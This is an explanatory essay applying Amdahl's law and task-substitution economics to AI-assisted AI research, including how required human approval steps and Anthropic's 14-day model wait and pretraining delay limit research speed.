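# Amdahl's law and required human steps in models of automated AI research

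## Amdahl's law and the stages of AI research

Amdahl's law is the rule from computer engineering that speeding up part of a process can never make the whole process take less time than the part that stays slow. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. People who study the future of AI now apply it to AI research. AI systems write much of the code and run many of the experiments that go into their successors, and people do the rest. If people must keep doing some of that work, the law appears to limit how fast the research can go.

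### From parallel computers to a formula

By the mid-1960s many designers believed that single computers had reached their limits and that further gains would come from combining many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, reported that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went to "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so it could not be divided among extra processors. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. On those figures, housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort to increase parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

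His paper contains no equations. The formula that bears his name comes from adding up times. Take a job that lasts a time T. Let p be the share of T that someone manages to accelerate, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. The untouched part still takes (1 − p)T, and the accelerated part now takes pT/s. Divide the old total by the new one and T cancels:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

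As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). Amdahl's range roughly fits this formula. Halving 40% leaves 20%, which gives a limit of 1/0.20, or five. Cutting 40% to a third of its size gives a limit of 7.5, slightly above the top of his range.

Now suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can accelerate 90 of them. The other ten days stay as they are.

| Speedup of the 90 days | Days they now take | Total days | Overall speedup |
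|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 9 | 19 | 5.3x |
| 100x | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9.2x |
| 1,000x | 0.09 | 10.09 | 9.9x |
| Without limit | 0 | 10 | 10x |

Going from 100x to 1,000x saves less than a day. Cutting the ten slow days to five, with the rest at 100x, would shorten the project to 5.9 days, a 17x speedup. When the accelerated part takes up a small share of the original time, the maximum overall speedup is very low. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example where producing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by 1.235x, and an infinitely fast generator would speed it up by 1.25x.

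The arithmetic is correct, but it holds only for a job whose parts run one after another. Real work is rarely like that, as *Between Spark and Silicon* also points out. Its duration depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps where each has to wait for the one before. If a ten-day human review happens during a thirty-day computer run, the review doesn't delay the work, so making it instant would save no time.

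The formula also assumes that the job stays the same. In a caption to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel noted that the sequential part can shrink to a negligible share on larger problems, which makes very large numbers of processors efficient. Similarly, a laboratory with fast AI might run a hundred experiments for every human decision where it used to run one. Each decision would take as long as before but would guide more research. Whether this speeds up progress depends on the value of the 99 additional experiments.

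*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people do with AI. AI agents correspond to processors, and routine subtasks to the work that can be done in parallel. A person has to handle whatever is new in a task, one thing at a time. Adding agents therefore gets more routine work done in the same time but does not help with exploring the unfamiliar. The analogy is clear, but the limit on speedup follows from the assumption that only people can handle novelty. The paper's simulations run its own model, so they cannot show whether that assumption is true of AI research.

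### How a company makes a frontier model

Researchers building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, repeat a loop of small tests many times before the company commits a large part of its computing power to one big training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, which suggest new ideas. Designing an experiment mostly means writing code and preparing data. After the loop, the company carries out the large training run, evaluates the model, and decides whether to go further with it.

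| Stage | What happens | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Researchers decide which changes to data, architecture or training deserve a test | Labour, above all judgement |
| Writing code | Engineers turn an idea into something a computer can run, and check it | Labour |
| Running experiments | Small models train with and without the change | Computing power and elapsed time |
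| Reading results | Researchers work out whether the change helped, and why | Labour |
| Large training run | The company trains the full-size model | Computing power and elapsed time |
| Evaluation | Staff and outsiders test what the model can do and whether it is safe | Labour, computing power and elapsed time |
| Decision to proceed | Managers approve a larger run, internal use or release | A human decision |

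AI helps most directly where labour sets the pace, and so far it has helped unevenly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. Research taste, which means choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them, has proved harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

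Anthropic also reports a bottleneck that it describes in terms of Amdahl's law. Once Claude was producing far more code, human review began to slow the work down. The table puts writing and reviewing code in the same row, so a single figure for "coding" can hide a difference in speed between them.

Experiments are limited by a different resource, computing power. Tadepalli (2026) says in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. This experiment compute, which laboratories use to test ideas, is separate from what the final training run uses. Writing code faster gets experiments into the queue sooner but does not add chips to run them on.

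Some stages take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that it can take a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model. One reason is that a result on small models may not hold at full size. At Anthropic, for example, a team of Claude agents did very well on an open problem in AI safety, designing every experiment themselves, but their method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A full-size training run can also occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and Chan and colleagues describe monitoring it as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. AI may catch a failing run earlier, but it won't make a run that is going well finish sooner unless someone also finds a more efficient way to train.

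The decision to proceed takes very little labour or computing power. It differs from the other stages in why people do it. People write code and read results because they have been better at it than machines, which can change with the next model. But they approve a release because a company policy or a law gives them the job, and a better model doesn't change that. A required human step is a serial step that a rule reserves for people, whatever AI can do. It can be very short, and how much it slows research depends a good deal on its length.

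The table's seven rows are also too few to cover all the work of AI research. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman lists activities that simple models of AI research tend to leave out, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, and the informal trials that staff call "vibe checks". He expects new kinds of work to appear as AI models grow more complex, and some of it to be hard to automate. If he is right, p will be harder to bring close to 1 than the table suggests.

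### Faster researchers and faster progress

Much of the disagreement about how much AI speeds up AI research comes from using "uplift" for different quantities. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers and engineers do their own work with AI. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities or algorithms improve because of AI assistance. It is usually smaller than labour uplift, because progress depends on more than labour.

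Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines labour uplift through a thought experiment in which a company could have all its staff think, type and talk X times faster if they gave up AI assistance. The labour uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent between that offer and its present situation. Multiplying the number of staff by X would be worth much less than speeding them up by X. Having AI do 90% of the work would also, on many ways of counting, be worth much less than a tenfold speedup. Estimating how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI can overstate the uplift, because that work may include low-value jobs that nobody would have done by hand.

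A model from Redwood Research converts labour uplift into a progress multiplier. In it, progress in algorithms is proportional to labour uplift to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a labour uplift of 4x speeds up algorithmic progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. But by Redwood's estimate, better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75x as fast (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third). Doubling it would take a labour uplift of about 5.3x.

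The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and these would turn the same 4x into about 1.3x or 2.1x.

The 4x figure came from Anthropic's survey of its staff about Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Redwood Research found this hard to believe, and estimated that the AI Futures Project's model would require around 8x. The gap between 5x or 8x and 40x may reflect a difference in what was measured more than a deep disagreement about how research works. If the survey mostly captured a general impression of being more productive, its 4x was not a labour uplift in the strict sense, and the two sides were discussing different quantities.

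Measures of AI's effect on research can differ widely even for the same people in the same months. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging about eight times as much code per person as before AI agents. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assumed that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and that AI did not help with the other half. From this he inferred a labour uplift of about 2.8x, which the Redwood Research formula for algorithms converts to research progress of about 1.77x. He presents this as his own view, and others at METR disagree with it. Lines of code are also a poor measure if AI writes more of them for the same function.

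In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works in the other direction, from a doubling of the pace of capabilities progress at Anthropic to the labour uplift it implies. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of that speedup, or 4x to 9x. She raises her guess to about 10x because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. If her assumptions hold, reading "twice as fast" as staff working at double speed greatly understates the labour uplift.

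### Takeoff models and the human step

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of AI research. The modeller specifies how labour and computing power combine to produce progress, and how progress increases the research that AI can do, then simulates this feedback loop over time. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the main analysis in this literature starts from full automation, when AI can do every task in AI research. Modellers then ask whether the supply of AI research labour would grow fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. Because full automation leaves no tasks for humans, the results cannot show a human bottleneck.

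Three groups have done much of the modelling. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a few years. Forethought is a research non-profit that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI and its computing power, and has built GATE, an economic model of automation.

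Suppose a company automates every step of AI research except one, which people still do. If that step used to take a tenth of the time, Amdahl's formula limits the overall speedup to 10x. But the formula treats the tenth as fixed. It doesn't account for whether the company would still need the step as often, or whether more automated work could replace some of the human work.

The code figures from Anthropic suggest that this matters in practice. Kwa calculates that if researchers needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled their output of code, because the other half of the job would have held it back. They produced eight times as much. Some of the extra may be padding, but three quarters of all the code would have to be padding for the figures to fit fixed proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*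 (2026) derives a limit on research that holds even with unlimited computing power. The limit depends on the share of tasks that only people can do and on how well other tasks can substitute for them, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. This leaves open how much one human step slows research, and how much of that slowdown comes from Amdahl's law rather than from a modeller's added assumptions.

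## A required human step as a limit on research speed

### The cap on cycles

Suppose a company develops its models in 180-day cycles. Its researchers and their AI systems spend 170 days preparing, training and testing a model, and a committee then spends ten days deciding whether to approve it. Company policy forbids anyone to start the next cycle until the committee has finished. AI can shorten the 170 days, but the committee's review is a required human step that takes ten days however capable the AI becomes.

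Let T be the original length of a cycle, h the length of the human step, and s the speedup of everything else. A cycle now takes (T − h)/s + h days, so the number of cycles in a year goes up by a factor of

T / ((T − h)/s + h)

This is Amdahl's formula with h/T as the share that stays slow, so the ceiling is T/h, which here is 180/10, or 18.

| AI speedup of the 170 days | Days they now take | Length of a cycle in days | Cycles per year, compared with before | Human step as a share of the cycle |
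|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 180 | 1x | 6% |
| 2x | 85 | 95 | 1.9x | 11% |
| 10x | 17 | 27 | 6.7x | 37% |
| 25x | 6.8 | 16.8 | 10.7x | 60% |
| 250x | 0.68 | 10.68 | 16.9x | 94% |
| Without limit | 0 | 10 | 18x | 100% |

With a 2x speedup, the committee's review has little effect, and the company gets 1.9x as many cycles instead of 2x. At 17x, the review and the rest of the work each take ten days, and the company gets 9x as many cycles, half the limit set by the review. Beyond that point, halving the review increases output more than doubling the AI's speed. At 25x, for example, the review takes up 60% of the cycle and the company gets 10.7x as many cycles. Doubling the AI's speed again would raise that to 13.4x, while cutting the review to five days would raise it to 15.3x. Staff therefore have more reason to press for a shorter review as the AI gets faster.

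The 18x speedup also depends on how long the company's cycles originally took. A ten-day step limits any company to about 36 cycles a year, which is only three times as many as before for a company that already finished one every 30 days.

### How often the step comes and what waits for it

The ten days can be split among many short approvals, none of which would look like much of a bottleneck by itself. Sixty approvals of four hours each add up to 240 hours, or ten days. If the approvals must happen one after another and the research stops for each, the ceiling is again 18x.

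Those four hours must include all the time between when work stops and when it restarts. A reviewer may need only four hours to read a request but not open it until the next morning. If requests wait 12 hours on average before review, each approval takes 16 hours, sixty approvals take 40 days, and the ceiling falls from 18x to 4.5x. AI agents that work nights and weekends lengthen these waits because they can file requests at any hour.

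An approval causes no delay while a longer experiment runs alongside it, but it can cause one if the experiment gets faster. Suppose a reviewer spends four hours on a plan while an experiment runs for six, and the researchers need both before they can go on. If the experiment took only one hour, the researchers would spend three hours waiting for the reviewer. A company that measures how long approvals delay its work today can therefore underestimate the delay they will cause once the rest of the work is faster.

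The cap disappears if the next cycle can start before the review of the last one is over. In rough outline, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training and file a fingerprint of each with an auditor. For a fixed number of days after that, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing, while training continued. If the developer files a checkpoint every two days and each one waits ten days, every checkpoint is delayed, but a new one still becomes available every two days.

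The rule could instead bar the developer from training the next checkpoint until the wait is over, which would add the ten days back to every cycle. annawang decided against this because developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate during the delay, ready for use as soon as training resumed.

### Reviews that grow with the work

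The example so far assumes that the committee's review takes ten days regardless of how much research it covers. That may be realistic when the human step is signing a form, but it is less realistic when a person has to understand what the AI has done, as the people who review Claude's code at Anthropic do.

*The Novelty Bottleneck*, by Jacky Liang, models this second situation. A task consists of E decisions. A share of them, written ν, is "novel", meaning that the AI agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those, and also spends time checking the agent's output, correcting its errors and dividing the task into pieces that it can handle. Liang takes each of these costs to be proportional to the size of the task, so total human effort is

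H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing, per decision. A task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better agents make the number in brackets smaller, but as long as it stays above zero, effort keeps growing in step with the task.

The model rests on five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a similar amount of instruction.
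- Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant.
- Checking output means inspecting at least a fixed fraction of it.
- The person knows from the start what they want.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

Liang acknowledges that these assumptions build the proportional growth into the model. In the simulations with 30% of decisions novel, the person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort needed to specify one novel decision. With a more capable agent, which makes fewer mistakes and catches most of those it does make, this falls to 0.36. Specifying novel decisions accounts for 0.30 of that, because the simulation keeps their share at 30% for the better agent too. In practice, a more capable agent would probably find fewer decisions novel.

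If human effort grows this way, the human step limits research more severely than T/h suggests. Suppose the company doubles the amount of research in each cycle. If review time is fixed, the committee still takes ten days, and the company gets twice as much research from each cycle. In Liang's model, the committee needs twenty days, so the company gets no more research per day of review than before. More reviewers could share the work, but in the model they also have to coordinate, which limits how many are worth adding.

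The model predicts that human effort stays flat as tasks grow if the agent can do the whole task, and otherwise grows in proportion to the task. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and also the one most likely to be wrong. An agent that learned on the job could make this prediction fail. If the chance that a decision needs human input fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on through the task, a person would have to specify about 7.5 decisions out of 1,000, and only about 8.2 out of 2,000. One high-level instruction might also settle many smaller questions, and tests or formal proofs could replace much of the human checking.

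Human effort can become very small even when it stays proportional to the length of the task. Liang calculates how often a person must check a long chain of steps to keep each stretch between checks at least 80% likely to be free of errors. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the person must check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a task of 1,000 steps. At 99.9%, they must check every 223 steps, or about four times. Liang's main point is that the number of checks still grows with the length of the task, and Liang notes that each added "nine" of reliability takes roughly as much engineering effort as the last. But each nine also cuts the number of checks about tenfold, so for a task of a given size, a few more nines leave a person with almost nothing to check.

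The studies that Liang cites don't settle this. They mostly show that the AI tools of 2025 helped less with unfamiliar work than with routine work. As the paper describes them, none measures how human effort grows with the size of a task.

How much a required human step slows research depends largely on what the person must do. If a named manager must approve each training run, approval takes about as long for a large research programme as for a small one. But if someone must read and understand every change to the training code, Liang's problem arises even if the AI never makes a mistake.

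### Doing more in each cycle

When the length of the review is fixed, the company can still try to get more research done in each cycle, because T/h limits only the number of cycles. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl with a similar argument in 1988. He said that people who get a larger computer tend to take on a larger problem and run it for about as long as before, so the sequential part matters less.

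The company could leave its cycle at 180 days. If AI makes the other work 25 times faster, staff and AI systems can do in 170 days what used to take 4,250, so the company does 25 times as much research per year with the same number of cycles. If it instead kept the amount of work per cycle the same and made the cycles as short as possible, it would do only 10.7 times as much research, because it would spend 60% of its time waiting for the committee. It could also choose a length in between, such as 50 days, which would give it 3.6 times as many cycles as before and about 21 times as much research.

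With longer cycles, the company loses less time to reviews but has fewer chances to use one cycle's results in the next. How much that matters depends on the research. For example, researchers might be looking for the best of 1,024 values for a training setting. Each test shows whether the value they tried was too high or too low, but they see the results only at the end of a cycle.

| Tests in each cycle | Cycles needed | Total tests |
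|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Suppose researchers need to narrow a range of possible values to about a thousandth of its width. With one test per cycle, they halve the range each time and need ten cycles. With three tests at once, they divide it into four each time and need only five. Running more tests per cycle therefore reduces the number of cycles. The first few cycles saved require few extra tests, but getting from ten cycles down to one takes about a hundred times as many tests. If AI has made tests a hundred times cheaper, and there is enough computing power to run them, this may be worthwhile.

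This works because the researchers can list all 1,024 settings in advance. In other research, this is often impossible because a surprising result may suggest an experiment nobody would have listed. Running more of the planned experiments is then a poor substitute for seeing the result. Liang thinks most important discoveries are like this, each depending on an understanding of the one before.

But steps that depend on each other are slow only if something slow happens between them. As Liang also points out, an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year of such steps in a few days. If the company's rule requires approval once per cycle and leaves AI free to act in between, the AI can run a long chain of experiments within a single cycle, each based on the results of the last, without waiting for the committee.

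Research has to wait for human approval when it needs knowledge or a tool that is unavailable until then. If nobody may start a full-size training run without permission, no number of small experiments can fully show how a method behaves at that scale. If nobody may use a new model for research until a review is over, researchers have to keep using the old one. How much they lose depends on how much better the new one is.

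### Two delays at Anthropic

Anthropic has recently introduced delays of both kinds. In late November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps the company was taking on its own. One is a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time. He would like legislation to set it at 60 to 90 days for frontier developers, with an agency able to extend it.

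The other step is a delay to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

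Both delays can limit research in the same way as a human review, because a rule fixes their length and faster AI does not shorten them. They are not strictly human reviews, since enforcing them would require only a calendar.

The simplest way to estimate the effect of the 14-day wait is to add up the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits total 84 days. Even assuming, for the sake of argument, that no progress takes place during the waits, he considers 84 days far too little.

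Research continues with older models during the waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They explain that the resulting delay is smaller than the waits added together because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's own estimates, including one for the pretraining delay.

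| Rule | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
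| 60- to 90-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he describes those for the longer wait as very uncertain. His figures assume that the company keeps to the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Because both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate models would be.

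A 14-day wait before each new model is used can postpone a milestone by a few weeks. Suppose each model would make research 20% faster than the one before. During the wait, staff work at the old speed and take 14 days to do what would take about 11.7 days with the new model, so each wait delays research by about 2.3 days. After twelve such models, research is about nine times as fast and the total delay is 28 days. If all research had stopped during each wait, the total delay would have been 168 days.

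The loss from each wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up the research. A rule like this hardly slows research while AI contributes little, but it begins to matter as models do more of the work and successive models improve more quickly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) similarly concludes that limiting the computing power companies may spend on capabilities research would slow them immediately, while the benefits of making them use older models are more long-term.

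The pretraining delay has a far smaller estimated effect than the 14-day wait, even though it lasts six weeks, three times as long. Lifland's explanation is that the delay does not stop research and development. Anthropic's staff can still use their present models and test ideas on a smaller scale. When the big run begins in January, it can use any better algorithms they have found in the meantime, which is the accumulation annawang wanted to avoid. The model arrives later but should also be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. By contrast, the 14-day wait delays the AI that does the research, and it recurs with every new frontier model instead of affecting a single run.

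Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. That may well be true for a company whose next product comes out six weeks late, but in the AI Futures Project's model, work done during the delay makes up for almost all of it. If Anthropic had also stopped its capabilities research for those six weeks, it would have made up almost none of the delay.

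## Human-only tasks and complementarity between tasks

Adding people to a committee doesn't shorten a ten-day review, but much of the work in AI research goes faster when more people share it. If ten people need a month to read through a batch of experimental results, twenty can probably do it in little more than half the time. For this kind of work, the limits on research are the amount of work and the number of people who can do it.

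The human-only task share, written m, is the share of research work that AI cannot do or is not allowed to do, weighted by the labour each task took before AI. If a company has 1,000 researchers and engineers, and AI learns to do what 900 of them were doing, m is 10%. How much more research the company can then do depends on whether extra automated work can make up for a shortage of human-only work.

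### How tasks combine

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. It takes a kind of average of how much of each task gets done, and the elasticity of substitution determines how much the scarcest tasks lower that average. For research tasks, this number is called the task elasticity, σ. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about σ% less of it relative to the other.

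In symbols, research output R is

R = [w₁ × r₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + w₂ × r₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where r₁ is how much of the first task gets done compared with before AI, and w₁ is the share of the original labour that went into it. The shares add up to 1, so ten times as much of every task gives ten times as much research. At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes R = 1/(w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + …).

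Suppose writing code and judging results each took half the labour, and AI then made code plentiful while people judged the same number of results as before.

| Task elasticity | How the tasks combine | Research with 10x the code | Research with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions: the scarcer task sets the output | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | Complements: more code helps, but less and less | 1.8x | 2x |
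| 1 | Each 1% more code adds about 0.5% more research | 3.2x | No limit |
| 2 | Substitutes: code can replace judgement | 4.3x | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between writing code and judging results is below 1, even unlimited code cannot raise research output past a fixed limit. If it is above 1, a company could stop judging results and still make some progress. If it is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, research stops when nobody judges any results, but enough code can make up for any smaller shortage of judging.

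A modeller who chooses an elasticity of 1 therefore removes the human bottleneck by assumption. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make this choice in a model of the whole economy and find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. They say that the choice rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, and that they consider such bottlenecks important.

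### The ceiling with unlimited AI labour

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the CES function to AI research with σ below 1. The resulting ceiling on research output takes a few steps to derive.

With σ below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative. As AI does more and more of the automated tasks, their terms in the sum shrink to zero, which leaves only the human-only tasks, with a combined weight of m. All the staff now work on those tasks, so each one gets 1/m times as much labour as before. The sum is therefore m × (1/m)^((σ − 1)/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives

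Ceiling = m^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is a multiple of what the same staff would produce without AI. Tadepalli proves that no other way of assigning the staff can produce more.

| Human-only task share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 2.7x | 4x | 5.9x |
| 25% | 4x | 7.2x | 16x | 35x |
| 10% | 10x | 27x | 100x | about 370x |
| 1% | 100x | 720x | 10,000x | about 130,000x |

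At σ = 0 the ceiling is 1/m. Since m = 1 − p, where p is the share of the work that AI accelerates, this is the limit in Amdahl's law. The full law follows if AI is a tool that makes staff s times faster at a share p of their work. With fixed proportions, research that used to take one unit of labour now takes p/s units for the accelerated tasks and 1 − p for the others. The same staff then produce 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as much research, which is Amdahl's formula with labour in place of time.

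The ceiling depends heavily on σ when m is small. Tadepalli says no estimate of σ exists for AI research, so he takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, and also tries values from 0 to 0.83. With m at 10%, the ceiling over that range runs from 10x to more than 700,000x.

His 0.61 may well be too high. He notes that models like GATE draw their task elasticities from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses similar studies but treats their results as an upper bound on σ. When machines become cheaper, firms also move more tasks from people to machines, so capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another. The paper therefore uses 0.3, which would lower the ceiling for m = 10% from about 370x to 27x. But that value is for the American economy, and research tasks inside an AI company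 could be easier or harder to substitute for one another.

### When AI labour is limited

No company has unlimited AI labour. Let X be the amount it has, as a multiple of the labour of its human staff. Each automated task then gets X/(1 − m) times its original labour, and at σ = 0.5 research output is

R = 1 / ((1 − m)²/X + m²)

When m is 10%, AI labour equivalent to ten times the staff gives 1/(0.081 + 0.01), or about 11x. AI labour equivalent to a hundred times the staff gives 1/(0.0081 + 0.01), or about 55x.

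| AI labour compared with staff | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10x | 11x | 11x |
| 100x | 10x | 55x | 68x |
| 1,000x | 10x | 93x | 207x |
| Without limit | 10x | 100x | about 370x |

In the first row, σ makes almost no difference. People and AI together supply 11 times the original labour, and in this model they cannot produce more than 11 times the original research however they divide the tasks. Automating more tasks, so that m fell from 10% to 1%, would leave output at 11x. The same AI labour would have to cover more tasks, and some staff would go back to tasks that AI can also do.

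As AI labour grows, the human-only tasks become the main constraint. At σ = 0.5 and 100 times the staff, doubling the AI labour again raises output from 55x to 71x, while halving m to 5% raises it to 87x. A company could therefore get a large speedup from its first AI researchers and see little sign of a human bottleneck until it had many more of them.

### Staff who can move and decisions that must wait

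All these figures assume that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the human-only tasks and do them as well as the people already there. In the company of 1,000, this raises the labour going into human-only tasks from 100 people's worth before AI to 1,000 people's worth afterwards.

When m is 10%, moving the other 900 people to the remaining work raises every ceiling tenfold. If they cannot do that work, the ceiling drops from about 370x to 37x at σ = 0.61, and from 100x to 10x at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0, it drops from the 10x that Amdahl's law allows to 1x, which means that unlimited AI labour adds nothing.

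How many people could move to the remaining human tasks depends on the work. People who used to write code can probably learn to review it, but choosing research directions is harder to divide among more people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Putting ten times as many people on that decision would probably improve it somewhat, but it's hard to believe it would make the choice ten times as good.

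In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas observes that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews. Having a second developer wait for the same review would not make it come sooner, because waiting for one decision cannot be divided among people.

A tiny amount of human labour can therefore delay a great deal of research. Suppose the approval committee from the earlier example has five members, who each spend ten full days on every 180-day cycle, and the company has 1,000 research staff. The committee's work takes 50 person-days out of 180,000, or about 0.03%. If m is this share, the ceiling formula gives 3,600x even at σ = 0. But each cycle still needs the committee's ten days, so the company can complete at most 18 times as many cycles.

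A higher σ would raise the 3,600x figure but would not shorten the review. It could still increase what the company gains from doing more research between approvals.

### Weak links in economic growth

The idea that slow, essential tasks hold back everything else comes from the economics of growth. In 1967 William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors take up more of it. In 2019 Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this observation to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

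They also applied the argument to research, using a CES function in which machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. If AI takes over more tasks once and then stops, the effect depends on the elasticity:

- Below 1, research gets a one-time boost, and in the usual case, where a larger stock of ideas gives less than proportional help in finding new ones, the economy's long-run growth rate doesn't change.
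- At 1, the long-run growth rate rises permanently.
- Above 1, people are no longer necessary for research, and growth can become explosive even if AI never takes over another task.

Growth can continue even with an elasticity below 1 and a fixed number of researchers if automation keeps going. Suppose AI takes over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the labour on each one grows exponentially. In the ceiling formula, each halving of m doubles the ceiling at σ = 0 and quadruples it at σ = 0.5. The ceiling over time therefore depends on how quickly m shrinks as well as how large it is today.

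Aghion and his co-authors add that natural laws can also create bottlenecks, by making some essential tasks hard to improve even for a superintelligence. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants improved only modestly and thermodynamics limits their further gains. Economic growth did not speed up over that period, which fits an elasticity below 1 but may have other explanations.

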